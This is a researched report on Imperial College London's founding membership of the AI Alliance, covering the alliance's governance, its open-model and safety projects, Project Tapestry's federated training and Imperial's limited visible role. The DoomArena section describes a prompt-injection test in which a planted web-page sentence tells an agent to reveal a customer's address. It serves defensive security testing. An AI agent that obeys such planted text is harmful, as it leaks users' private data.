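# Imperial College London's membership of the IBM and Meta AI Alliance

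## What the AI Alliance is and how it is run

Imperial College London was one of more than 50 founding members of the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023. It has since grown to about 200 members and incorporated in the United States as two non-profits. It is separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a cybersecurity coalition that Nvidia, IBM and others formed in July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

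### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts, or lets others adapt, to many tasks. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to input. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model on their own machines and train it further, while everyone else has to go through the developer.

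A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. When the alliance launched, developers could use OpenAI's models only with the company's permission, according to Weiss's Fortune article *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023). Google and Amazon did not let researchers fully download their models either. The companies cited competition and safety.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer discloses nothing about its data and code. Open-source AI is a stricter category, though people disagree about how strict it should be. The best-known test is the Open Source AI Definition, written by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, almost eleven months after the alliance began (Open Source Initiative, 2024).

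Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

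Most of the argument is about whether data information can fall short of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* bases the rule on what the law allows. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on and explain where to get data that is public or for sale. They need only describe in detail the data that nobody may share, such as patients' records. Critics want all of the training data, arguing that outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce a system or check its security. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine.

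The alliance itself used "open" broadly enough to include open-weight models with conditions attached. At its launch, it described its members as the creators of some of the most used "open models", including Meta's Llama 2, StarCoder and BLOOM. When volunteers later tried out the Initiative's definition on existing systems, Llama 2 failed. BLOOM and StarCoder2, StarCoder's successor, would probably have passed with different licences, while OLMo and Pythia, two models from non-profit research groups, passed as they were. The Initiative added that these results were not certifications. One obstacle for Llama 2 was that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it, a condition noted in ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*

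### The launch

The founding list had 57 names, including IBM and Meta. It included chipmakers and older computing companies such as AMD, Intel, Dell and Oracle, and younger AI companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. NASA, the US National Science Foundation, the physics laboratory CERN and the Cleveland Clinic were also on it. Eighteen of the names were universities or parts of universities, and Imperial was the only British one among them. The alliance's headline used the phrase "Founding Members and Collaborators" without marking which was which, but Imperial's statement in the announcement used the words "founding member".

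OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all absent from the alliance. ITPro suggested this might be because the first four had joined a different group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Weiss thought the alliance appeared to be an attempt to challenge the dominance of companies like these. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research laboratory, told him that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". When asked which ones, Gil implied that the answer was obvious but did not name any.

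The founders recruited members before settling how the alliance would be run. In the launch announcement, they promised member-run working groups on each of the alliance's objectives, which ranged from safety benchmarks to hardware and public policy. They would then set up a governing board and a technical oversight committee to advance the projects and set common standards. Gil told Weiss that the details of governance were still unsettled and that the result might be an external non-profit.

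### What a member takes on

Members therefore joined before the alliance had written down what membership involved. Dartmouth College, an American university and another founding member, is the best-documented case. In January 2024 its provost, David Kotz, told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, that the alliance's early work had gone into formalising the partnerships between members. In the article, *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth's entry into AI Alliance*, he raised basic questions, including "What are the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group?"

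Dartmouth joined after Alexy Khrabrov, a former Dartmouth researcher who ran an open-source science community at IBM, approached George Cybenko, an engineering professor at the college. The administration then reviewed and accepted IBM's invitation. Kotz wanted the college to be "at the table" with the companies building AI tools. Cybenko hoped for access to the companies' resources, which academic research could not match, and for student internships. The director of Dartmouth's centre for AI in health hoped for data from more varied groups of patients. These were one university's expectations about a month after the launch, and Imperial may have joined by a different route and with different hopes.

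The alliance has since published terms. Only organisations can be members, as the AI Alliance explains in its help centre, and by October 2026 they could apply by invitation only, on the AI Alliance's *Join our community* page. Joining the research and education side costs nothing. In exchange the AI Alliance expects each member to put time, talent or assets into at least one working group or project. The working groups cover six areas:

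- skills, education and exploratory research
- safe and trusted AI
- AI agents and tools
- AI hardware
- open foundation models and datasets
- advocacy and policy

They meet regularly, and the AI Alliance expects members to take part, according to its *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*. It gives no figure for how much they should take part.

The alliance looks for members with a record of open work, a commitment of money, staff, software or computing power, and a contribution to the diversity of its membership. It also looks for influence, which the AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* describes as strengthening the alliance's ability to lead through its activities and reputation. A well-known university partly meets that criterion just by being listed as a member, whether or not its staff do any work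 for the alliance.

A researcher does not need an employer's membership to take part, because anyone may sign up for a working group or contribute code through the alliance's GitHub pages. On GitHub, the AI Alliance separates "Supported" projects, which one or more members lead and manage, from "Managed" projects, which the alliance owns, so its name on a project does not show who did the work.

The help-centre terms on fees come from a copy dated January 2026, two years after Imperial joined. They indicate what the alliance now expects of a university, but are only weak evidence of what Imperial agreed to in 2023.

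### From coalition to two non-profits

On 20 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two closely linked bodies to expand its projects and raise substantial money for them. One is a 501(c)(3) organisation and the other a 501(c)(6), labels that come from sections of the US tax code. The AI Alliance explains that a 501(c)(3) serves charitable, educational or scientific purposes, and that donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. It describes a 501(c)(6) as a business association that promotes its members' common interests, and says that gifts to it are not deductible.

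The 501(c)(3) body began as an "open AI research and education lab" to manage and support scientific and open-source projects. The founding co-chairs of its six-seat board were Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, and an unnamed representative of Meta. The other members were Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery, Greg Lindahl of the web archive Common Crawl, Rebecca Weiss of the benchmarking group MLCommons, and an unnamed representative of ETH Zurich, the only university on either board.

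The 501(c)(6) body took on policy, advocacy, industry standards and technology development. Its co-chairs also included Annunziata and a Meta representative, alongside Christopher Nguyen of the industrial AI company Aitomatic and Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow. The founders thus held a third of the research body's board seats and half of the advocacy body's. A separate steering committee continued to oversee the projects, with representatives of 20 member organisations that the alliance did not name in its announcement.

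Of the two bodies, only the advocacy association charges dues. Under its January 2026 terms, a company paid between $1,250 a year, if it had fewer than 100 staff, and $50,000, if it had 1,000 or more. By invitation, it could pay $75,000 and receive a seat on the steering committee. Most tiers also included the right to write "perspective pieces", which the company could delegate to someone else, such as an academic. By late July 2026 the AI Alliance had replaced these tiers with Platinum, Gold, Silver and start-up memberships, whose dues pay for policy work that includes briefing Congress and some lobbying. The association also gives the AI Alliance a way to raise funds for open-source projects, so the two bodies' roles overlap somewhat. A university can still belong to the free research body without joining the association or paying for its advocacy.

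The alliance has since renamed the research body the AI Alliance Community and the advocacy body the AI Alliance Innovation Association. In its 2025 announcement, the alliance called the Community a registered 501(c)(3), but according to the footer of the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page, in a copy of 30 November 2026, its application for that status is still pending with the US tax authority.

Membership kept growing. The alliance counted more than 180 organisations when it incorporated. The AI Alliance (2026) reported more than 200 on 8 April 2026, when it launched Project Tapestry, a plan to train open models across many sites. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, a notice for an alliance briefing, gave 205 organisations in 29 countries. These counts don't distinguish active members from inactive ones.

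### The founders' changing place on the boards

The boards themselves have shifted quickly. Dated copies of the alliance's website give four snapshots from 2026:

| Copy | Research and education body | Advocacy association |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Annunziata, Rebecca Weiss, Plehn, Lindahl; Meta and ETH Zurich "To be announced" | Annunziata, Hughes, Nguyen; Meta "To be announced" |
| 13 June | Annunziata, Rebecca Weiss, Plehn, Lindahl, Nguyen | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
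| 15 August | Annunziata (chairman), Nguyen, Yann LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | Annunziata |
| 29 November | Nguyen, LeCun, Rebecca Weiss, Lindahl, Plehn | Nobody named |

No one was ever publicly named to Meta's seats. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still showed them as vacant in April 2026, more than nine months after incorporation, and they had disappeared by June, when the alliance listed its directors on its "About" page. The same happened to ETH Zurich's seat. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who became the alliance's chief science adviser in April, had left Meta to co-found a company, so his board seat is not one of Meta's.

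In late July 2026, after Meta had lost its board seats, the alliance still showed Meta and IBM first in a row of member organisations on the association's recruitment page. This suggests that Meta had not withdrawn, but the evidence is modest because such a page can easily be out of date.

IBM's case is more recent and harder to interpret. In August the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as chair of the research body and as the association's only director. By 29 November his name had gone from both lists, leaving the association's blank. The alliance appears to have published no explanation, and none of the five newest posts on its blog at the end of November concerned the boards. He may have changed jobs or finished a term, or the page may have been partway through an edit. An incorporated association would ordinarily have directors, so a gap in the page is at least as likely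 as an empty board. IBM also still had visible ties to the alliance that autumn. An alliance meetup took place at an IBM office in October, a blog post of 5 November presented a technical design that IBM had helped to write, and the alliance's lead for Europe still worked from IBM's laboratory in Zurich.

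## What the alliance promised and produced on open models and safety tools

Two of the six objectives that the AI Alliance published at its launch covered safety tools and open models. Safety tools are software, benchmarks and guides for finding or reducing harmful, unreliable or insecure behaviour in AI systems. The alliance planned to develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools, to create "a catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools", and to encourage developers to use them. It also planned to "responsibly advance" many kinds of open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones that could help in areas such as climate and education.

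The plans announced at the launch had no dates or targets and did not require any member to release a model. The alliance wrote that it would "start or enhance" projects, so work members had already begun could count. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in the same announcement that sharing tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

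### The safety tools

In July 2025 the AI Alliance listed seven projects under governance, evaluation and safety on its GitHub site. Five had an icon that, according to a footnote, marks the alliance's own core projects. By October 2026 the alliance had a newer project list on its main website, and three of the seven were not on it.

| Project | Whose project, as listed in July 2025 | On the October 2026 list? |
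|---|---|---|
| AI Trust and Safety User Guide | The alliance's | Yes |
| Testing Generative AI Applications | The alliance's | Yes, with "Agent" added to the name |
| Evaluation Is for Everyone | The alliance's | Yes |
| Evaluation Reference Stack | The alliance's | Yes |
| Ranking AI Safety Priorities by Domain | The alliance's | No |
| DoomArena | No developer named | No |
| Unitxt | IBM Research | No |

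DoomArena is the most developed security tool of the seven, going by the alliance's descriptions. It tests AI agents, which carry out tasks using websites, databases and other software. The tester starts with an agent and a simulated environment, such as a web browser or a desktop computer. They then write a threat model, which sets out the parts of the environment an attacker can reach, and choose an attack from a library. DoomArena wraps the environment and inserts the malicious content into it while the agent works. A "success filter" then checks whether the attack achieved its aim.

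For example, a tester could assume that web pages are open to attack but the user is honest, plant a sentence on a page telling the agent to reveal a customer's address, and record whether the agent does so. By repeating the test with different defences, the tester can see which ones work and how much each interferes with the agent's ordinary tasks. A good result applies only to the attacks tested.

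The alliance's own Testing Generative AI Applications is closer to a course than a scanner. It gives business developers worked examples and teaching material they can reuse. Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so developers can check it against a known right answer, but a generative model may word its answer differently each time. The project starts from a company's requirements and use cases, and adapts existing evaluation methods to check whether an application meets them. General safety is mostly outside its scope, since the alliance describes it as going beyond "the general concerns of evaluation for safety, security, etc."

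The alliance's Evaluation Is for Everyone project helps developers find ready-made trust and safety tests, and a companion project, the Evaluation Reference Stack, packages popular tools for running them. The tests and tools often come from elsewhere, so much of the alliance's contribution here is selecting and packaging them. This can still be useful to a small company with no safety staff.

It is unclear how actively these projects are maintained. The July 2025 date is for the GitHub overview, so it is weak evidence about the code for each project. The testing project, first called "Achieving Confidence in Enterprise AI Applications", has had three names, which suggests that someone has kept revising it as agents became more common. DoomArena and Unitxt may still be well maintained by their developers, even though the alliance has dropped them from its list.

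Three years on, the alliance's October 2026 list of its main results does not include the promised catalogue. Evaluation Is for Everyone comes closest because it is meant to help people find evaluations, but the alliance does not describe it as a catalogue of vetted tools. Unitxt includes a large catalogue, but it is IBM's and consists of tools and data for benchmarking. The alliance may have published a catalogue elsewhere or folded the idea into another project.

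The alliance has produced more work on benchmarks, though mostly for measuring capability. GEO-Bench, developed mainly by member company ServiceNow, measures how well models interpret data about the Earth's surface. CUBE, short for Common Unified Benchmark Environment, gives developers a standard way to package benchmarks for AI agents, along with software for running them and a public registry. Of the listed projects, CUBE comes closest to the "evaluation standards" promised in 2023.

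### Specialised models and open data

A few specialised models also carry the alliance's name. The best known is SemiKong, a language model tuned for the semiconductor industry. Unlike Unitxt, it is a joint product, developed principally by Aitomatic, the Japanese chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, the Vietnamese company FPT Software and the alliance. The alliance calls it "fully open", which would require more than downloadable weights under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

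IBM Research and other members of a working group released chemistry models that process molecules written as text. One of them, SMI-TED, was trained on 91 million molecules from the public database PubChem and helps predict molecular properties. These small models fit the 2023 promise of scientific models better than SemiKong does.

The Open Trusted Data Initiative catalogues training datasets that have clear licences for open use, and records where each one came from and how people have changed it since. A developer could use these records to supply part of the data information that open-source AI requires. By October 2026 the alliance said the catalogue also scored datasets by trust. The alliance has built the kind of catalogue it promised in 2023, but for data.

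### Project Tapestry

SemiKong and the chemistry models are narrow, but Project Tapestry, launched in April 2026, is the alliance's attempt at a large general model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) gives the goal as a system "more performant than any other". Institutions in many countries would train one open base model together while keeping control of their own data. Each could then adapt the base to its own language, laws or industry and own the result, which the alliance calls a "sovereign derivative". The alliance plans to host the project in its non-profit research body, under a board drawn from the main contributors.

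LeCun's case for the project is that open weights give people a finished product but no part in making it. "Most of the world downloads the result," he writes. "Almost no one shapes the process." According to the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Annunziata said at an alliance event that open-weight models aren't truly open because they typically hide their training data and methods. The alliance took a less strict view in 2023, when it counted Llama 2 among its members' open models.

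### How the sites train one model

Tapestry relies on federated training, in which several sites train one model by exchanging weight updates while their data stays where it is. In *Consortium Training*, Wampler (2026) explains the idea with face recognition on phones. Each phone receives the model, trains it on its owner's face and sends back only an update, which the developer merges with those from millions of other phones. Tapestry would instead have tens of sites, each with a large computing cluster and data store. The AI Alliance (2026) prefers to call this "consortium training" because people associate federated learning with phones and other small devices.

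One cycle goes like this:

1. A coordinator sends the shared base model to every site.
2. Each site trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.
3. The site subtracts the weights it received from the weights it has now. The difference is its weight update, which it sends to the coordinator.
4. Maintainers review the updates and merge the ones they accept into the base model.
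5. The coordinator sends out the new base, and the cycle starts again.

An example with a single weight and two sites shows what merging does. It is a simplification, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the weight starts at 2.0. Site A trains on 300,000 documents and ends up at 2.6, so its update is +0.6. Site B trains on 100,000 documents and ends up at 1.8, so its update is −0.2. If the coordinator weights each update by the site's share of the documents, the merged update is:

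(0.75 × 0.6) + (0.25 × −0.2) = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40

The shared weight becomes 2.4. If the coordinator counted both sites equally instead, the merged update would be 0.20 and the weight would become 2.2. With the same training and data, a different rule gives a different model, because the rule determines how much influence each participant has.

The prototype in the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* addresses this by setting a minimum quality for updates and capping contributions so that no participant can capture the shared model. With a cap of 60% on any site's share, the merged update in the example would be 0.28. In June 2026 the AI Alliance's research agenda still included how to weight contributions and which existing open-weight model to start from. A real system would have billions of weights, and a plain average is only a rough guide to how it would merge updates, because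 Tapestry's designers plan to build on DiLoCo, a training method whose merging step uses a second optimiser to set how far the shared model moves.

Review is meant to resemble how open-source programmers handle changes to code. At the project's first planning workshop, in May 2026, Wampler proposed keeping a versioned history of contributions so that maintainers could undo a single site's update, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report* (2026). This is likely to be harder than undoing a change to software, because all later updates start from weights that already include the unwanted one, and subtracting it does not remove its influence on them.

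### The Milestone Zero results

The alliance completed its first trial, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. Its two proofs of concept involved four sites: BharatGen, a publicly funded AI programme in India; Monash University in Australia; and sites in Sydney and Virginia. The sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, and each kept its training data on site. The alliance describes the next stage as moving "from two nodes to many", which suggests that each run linked only two sites.

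When the sites did the same total amount of training but merged their work half as often, the result was about a third worse. The alliance's summary of the trial omits the size of the models and the measure used. The measure matters because a model with a third more error in training may be only slightly less useful in practice, while one that answers a third fewer questions correctly would be much worse. The figure also cannot be assumed to hold for larger models.

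Still, the direction of the result matters for the design. Sites thousands of kilometres apart can train together over the public internet because they exchange updates rarely. If rare merging reduces quality, they have to choose between a better model and lighter network use. The alliance had launched Tapestry based on earlier research in which distributed training matched conventional training. Milestone Zero doesn't contradict that research, but it shows that a group of real institutions won't automatically get the same result.

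Unequal hardware caused a second problem. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. Its model learned little from the other site as a result. This is awkward for a project that wants to include institutions with modest resources, since the best-equipped participants could learn the least from everyone else. Training did continue when a partner dropped off the network, with the remaining site working from the last update it had received.

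The alliance also reported a failure. The sites hoped to make a model reflect a particular culture by training it further on texts from that culture. This changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. For example, a model can give a more Egyptian answer to a survey question about obedience but the same advice as before to someone arguing with their parents.

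In June, a contributor submitted code to Tapestry's GitHub repository to test for such a gap, and it may be the code behind the alliance's finding. *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026) reports 11 runs, most of the later ones with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. jneums trained one copy of the model further on Arabic Wikipedia articles about subjects such as law, religion and family, and a control copy on a similar amount of Arabic text about subjects such as weather and sport. Both copies then answered a ten-question values survey, and jneums compared their answers with Egypt's position on a published map of national values.

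In the final run, on a version of Qwen without chat training, the first copy moved towards Egypt by 0.051 more than the control, about three times the variation between four samples of articles. But the copy itself moved only 0.039, short of the 0.05 pass mark jneums had set in advance, and the advantage over the control disappeared on the chat-trained version. An earlier run had produced a much stronger result, seven times its apparent noise, but it disappeared when jneums fetched new articles. That is a good reason to be cautious about any single run, including those in Milestone Zero.

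To measure behaviour, jneums had the model write free-form replies to dilemmas, and a second model matched each reply to the nearest of several possible actions. One run with a clear effect on survey answers found no change in behaviour, while a later run found a small shift towards Egypt. These runs give mixed evidence for a gap between survey answers and behaviour, although the alliance's summary states plainly that there is one.

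Closing that gap is one of the three aims of Milestone One, which the alliance scheduled for September to November 2026. The others are to train across more sites with unequal hardware and to turn draft rules for managing data into a framework that partners can sign. None of the newest posts on the AI Alliance's blog on 30 November appeared to report results from this stage. The alliance planned a first small base model for the end of 2026. Training at the scale of the leading companies' models would begin in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the project can find the computing power, data and money.

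### What keeping data local does for safety

Federated training lets a hospital or a national archive help train a model without handing over its records. This is useful where the law forbids sharing, and the institution still controls who sees the originals. Tapestry would not keep all data local, however. The Paris workshop also discussed data that participants would share openly, and data that the consortium could train on but not pass on.

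Even when the records stay where they are, the weight updates contain some information about them. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates produced by single training steps. The AI Alliance argues that its updates are less risky because each one combines the effects of hundreds or thousands of steps. That is a fair claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the records stay private. A finished model can also memorise a passage of its training data and repeat it to a user.

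A provisional working group on security and privacy is to study such leaks, according to the technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The group's list of possible protections includes differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record stands out, and secure aggregation, which lets a coordinator see the combined update but not each site's individual update. Secure aggregation could make updates harder to review, because maintainers who cannot see a site's update cannot easily reject it for being harmful or poor.

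A model trained on data that stays at each site can still learn to give dangerous instructions or false medical advice. Keeping the data local may even make these problems harder to catch, because the coordinator cannot inspect the texts behind an update and has to judge it by its effect on the model. Sites can also do their own safety training on the models they derive from the shared base, so two of these models may behave quite differently.

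In one of the runs by jneums, further training on the culturally grounded articles lowered the chat-trained model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 1.00 to 0.88. jneums thought the new training had eroded earlier safety training, since the version without chat training showed no such drop. One changed answer in eight would produce a drop of that size, so the result is only slight evidence of how often this happens. But it shows why each site needs to retest its model after training it on local data.

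Another provisional Tapestry group is to decide what evidence participants must produce before others accept their safety claims. In the technical work so far, neither the findings in the AI Alliance's summary of Milestone Zero nor the three aims of Milestone One concern harmful or insecure output.

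## Why Imperial joined and what it has contributed

Imperial's published reasons for joining the alliance come from one person, Professor Bob Shorten, then head of the Dyson School of Design Engineering. In Martineau's university news story, *Imperial joins international AI Alliance*, he welcomed Imperial's founding membership. He said that Imperial believed "community engagement is essential" for making AI trusted, responsible, transparent and auditable, and that it looked forward to working with "the Alliance community" towards those goals.

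### What Shorten's statement supports

Shorten presented engagement as a way to achieve the four qualities, but he did not explain how it would do so. He probably used "community" to mean the researchers and companies taking part, since he went on to mention the alliance's community, but the word could also mean the public. He may have been arguing that AI is easier to trust when many independent groups help to build and check it.

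Shorten's argument is compatible with releasing a model's weights but doesn't depend on it. Outside auditors, for example, check how a developer built a system and how it behaves. If they have the weights, they can run the model freely and look inside it. But they may also need records of the training data and earlier tests, which the weights don't contain, and a developer can give them private access to a closed model.

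The most direct call for openness in the story came from Alessandro Curioni, IBM's vice-president for research in Europe and Africa, who said that everyone must make sure people develop and use AI "in a responsible, transparent, and open way". Shorten also used "responsible" and "transparent", but not "open". One missing word in a press quotation is weak evidence, and Imperial was joining an alliance devoted to open development. Martineau also described open innovation as necessary for safe and responsible AI. Still, Curioni was giving IBM's view of the alliance, which is not evidence of Imperial's reasons for joining.

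Imperial did not announce any money, staff, model or project for the alliance. Much of the story is about AI research at the university, which involved nearly 300 academics and 800 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. One interdisciplinary programme, Imperial-X, had 100 researchers and more than 30 new projects. Imperial could have drawn on these people and projects, but Martineau did not link any of them to the alliance. Imperial did not mention any hopes like those of Dartmouth's staff in its announcement, though it may have had them.

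Imperial's relationship with IBM may also have played a part. The story quotes an IBM executive and nobody from Meta, and within six months IBM and Imperial had signed a separate agreement. Imperial is therefore more likely to have joined through IBM than through Meta, though this does not show who approached whom.

### The memorandum with IBM

The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two organisations intend to do together that is usually not legally binding. The fuller account is *Partnerships between universities and industry will make UK AI a success* (2024), a post on an Imperial blog by Juan Bernabé-Moreno, IBM's director of scientific research in Europe. He wrote in June that the agreement had been signed the month before, which puts the signing in May 2024. Panettieri's *What is IBM's Sustainability Strategy, And How Are Channel Partners Involved?*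 (2026), a timeline on a trade website, lists the agreement under August 2024, perhaps because Imperial's own report came out later.

The main goal was to pool the two organisations' engineering, computing and machine-learning resources to work on climate and sustainability. IBM would supply the technology, and Imperial's students and postdoctoral researchers would find ways to apply it to specific problems. Bernabé-Moreno argued that Britain had the computers, data and experts to do well in AI, but that its companies and universities were not working together closely enough.

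He also wrote that the memorandum "formalises a shared commitment to collaboration and openness" in all of IBM's and Imperial's future work on AI. His reason was that AI is too important to be "in just a few hands". IBM and Imperial would work with their alliance partners on industry-wide frameworks for everything from hardware to regulation. Imperial would contribute its research on the ethics and implications of AI, and IBM would contribute its experience of industry. The two also committed to taking part in EU research projects together, since Britain had recently rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund.

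This is the most specific plan on record for Imperial to work through the alliance, but it comes from IBM, since Bernabé-Moreno wrote the post alone. He did not say whether "openness" covered weights, code and data or only a willingness to work with others, and he named no framework, deadline or person in charge.

Imperial's own report, *A new phase of collaboration on sustainable futures between Imperial and IBM*, was more reserved. It described the joint work as building on both organisations' founding membership of the alliance. Imperial's president, Hugh Brady, spoke of innovation and shared values, and its vice-provost for research and enterprise, Mary Ryan, of sustainability and benefit to society. Of the four people quoted, only IBM's Bernabé-Moreno mentioned openness, in the phrase "protecting an ecosystem of open innovation". In the announcement of Imperial's membership, too, only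 IBM's representatives made the case for openness.

The report's list of research themes is long and tentative:

- On sustainability, the partners hoped to find new ways of reducing pollution and to analyse urban and remote areas with geospatial foundation models, which developers train on data about the Earth's surface.
- They proposed combining language models with models trained on satellite and other remote-sensing data, to study phenomena such as methane emissions.
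- They wanted to use foundation models to speed up the search for new materials.
- They might work together on AI for industries such as farming, energy and car-making, and on privacy, security and trustworthiness.

The work on privacy, security and trustworthiness is closest to the alliance's safety aims, but Imperial College London wrote only that the AI theme "could see" the partners pursue it. Shorten had a visible part in the alliance announcement and attended the signing of the memorandum, but neither account of the memorandum describes a role for him in carrying it out.

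### The flood model

Bernabé-Moreno used flooding to show how the partnership might work. If the partners wanted to map the parts of Britain most at risk from extreme weather, IBM would give Imperial foundation models trained on satellite images, climate forecasts and other data. An Imperial team would then fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task. For flood detection, these could be satellite images with the flooded areas marked. Imperial would share the resulting specialist model with IBM.

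He gave this as an illustration, beginning "Let's say, for example", and did not report that anyone at Imperial had started building such a model. In his example, Imperial shares the finished model with IBM, and he did not mention releasing it to anyone else. Even if such a model existed, it would be joint work between IBM and Imperial, and would count as an alliance contribution only if the two had brought it into an alliance project.

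IBM has built something very similar with another British partner. *Earth Observation Foundation Models For Region-specific Flood Segmentation*, by Tamura-Wicks, Dawson and colleagues, describes a flood-detection model for the UK and Ireland. The team started from Prithvi-EO, a foundation model for ordinary optical satellite images, and added radar images. Radar can penetrate the clouds that often cover a flooded area. The team tried fine-tuning Prithvi-EO directly for the task and also giving it a further round of general training. They concluded that such models can be adapted to new places and new kinds of satellite data relatively easily.

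Four of the six authors worked at IBM Research and two at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a British public research body. None gave Imperial as their employer. The council's Hartree Centre, a computing centre, also worked with IBM on a geospatial model for the UK that can detect flooding. The Hartree Centre's *Harnessing geospatial AI for environmental resilience* describes that model as open source. The two accounts may concern the same project. Imperial could have made a separate flood model, but neither account is evidence that it did.

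### Imperial in the alliance's records

When the AI Alliance announced its first two working groups, one was to work on safety and trust tools and the other on policy. These would have suited Imperial's interests, as stated in Shorten's goals and the later plan for joint work on regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's engineering school was involved in both groups, according to its student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian. Imperial did not mention a working group in its membership announcement or its report of the memorandum.

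Several alliance documents, described below, name the people or organisations behind particular pieces of work. They mention other universities but not Imperial. One is the AI Alliance's *Guide to Essential Competencies for AI*, which sets out what different groups, from the general public to AI researchers, need to know about AI. Others cover Project Tapestry and the alliance's boards.

| Document | Universities named as taking part |
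|---|---|
| Guide to Essential Competencies for AI | Cornell, Johns Hopkins, New York University, Notre Dame |
| Attendees at the Tapestry workshop, May 2026 | EPFL, IIIT-Delhi, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Stony Brook |
| Tapestry consortium, November 2026 | Monash, Stony Brook |
| Alliance boards, April 2026 | ETH Zurich, with no representative named |
| Alliance boards, November 2026 | None |

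The guide is the weakest evidence against an Imperial contribution, because the AI Alliance names only a few of the people it credits. It credits the members of its education and skills working group and the people who reviewed the guide at a workshop in September 2024, and an Imperial academic could have been in either group. The guide's directors came from IBM and Meta, and the AI Alliance also credits the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit, as a partner.

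The workshop list is more complete. In its report on the Paris meeting, the AI Alliance thanks every attendee, in person or online, and lists 46 people with their organisations. None is listed under Imperial, so probably nobody represented it. This doesn't show that Imperial was unusually inactive, because the attendees came from about 35 organisations and the alliance had more than 200 members, so at least four in five members sent nobody.

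Like nearly all the other members, Imperial was not a named partner in the consortium, the AI Alliance's most ambitious project. The alliance named only eight organisations in a copy of its website from 30 November 2026. Five were already taking part and three were joining for the next stage.

Stony Brook University in the US has been a more visible member than Imperial. It sent a researcher to the Paris workshop, appears on the consortium list, and included a comment about Tapestry in the announcement that it was joining. Imperial's announcement could not have mentioned Tapestry, because Imperial joined more than two years before the project existed. Still, the alliance has tended to publicise its partners, so the comparison makes a large Imperial role in Tapestry less likely.

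Smaller contributions would be harder to spot, because people who submit code often use usernames that don't identify their employer, and a researcher can attend a working group without being named in anything it publishes. Imperial could also have been one of the unnamed members of the AI Alliance's steering committee. The alliance expects its members to contribute, but that is not evidence that Imperial has done so.

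It is also unclear whether Imperial is still a member. The university described itself as a founding member in its report of the 2024 memorandum, but that would be true even if it had since left. A copy of the AI Alliance's member directory from 21 November 2026 shows only four names. The copy must leave out most of the members, probably because the page loads its list in parts, so it neither confirms nor rules out Imperial's membership.

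### Safety research outside the alliance

Imperial has its own AI safety research. When it joined the alliance, it was already a partner in a doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI, funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. *Caitlin Bentley*, a staff page on the centre's website, also lists Francesco Belardinelli of Imperial's computing department, who applies formal logic to AI. Researchers can use such methods to describe a system in precise logical statements and prove whether it could ever reach a forbidden state. This is a more concrete route to trusted AI than anything in Shorten's statement, but nothing connects it to the alliance.

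Imperial's memorandum with IBM is also separate from the alliance, except for the planned work on frameworks. Both accounts of the memorandum describe plans rather than finished research. Neither those accounts nor the membership announcement mentions a joint project between Imperial and Meta.

Imperial's partnership with the information company Thomson Reuters is much more specific. In December 2025, Quested reported in *Cambridge role in new AI research lab courtesy Canada-UK alliance* that the two would run a Frontier AI Research Lab at Imperial for five years, with the University of Cambridge also taking part. The lab's research programme includes safety and reliability. Alessandra Russo and Mary Ryan of Imperial appeared at its announcement alongside Jonathan Richard Schwarz of Thomson Reuters.

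## Criticism of the alliance's support for open models

Critics object that open models are unsafe, that companies call models "open" when they are not, and that the companies promoting openness stand to profit from it. Most of these critics were writing about open models in general or about Meta. Critics of the alliance itself have objected mainly to its lobbying.

### Safety

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights, because it cannot reach copies on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as a distinct problem of open-weight models in general. It adds that people can remove the safeguards more easily and use the models where nobody is monitoring,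 so misuse is harder to prevent and trace. It also recognises the benefits for research and for users with few resources.

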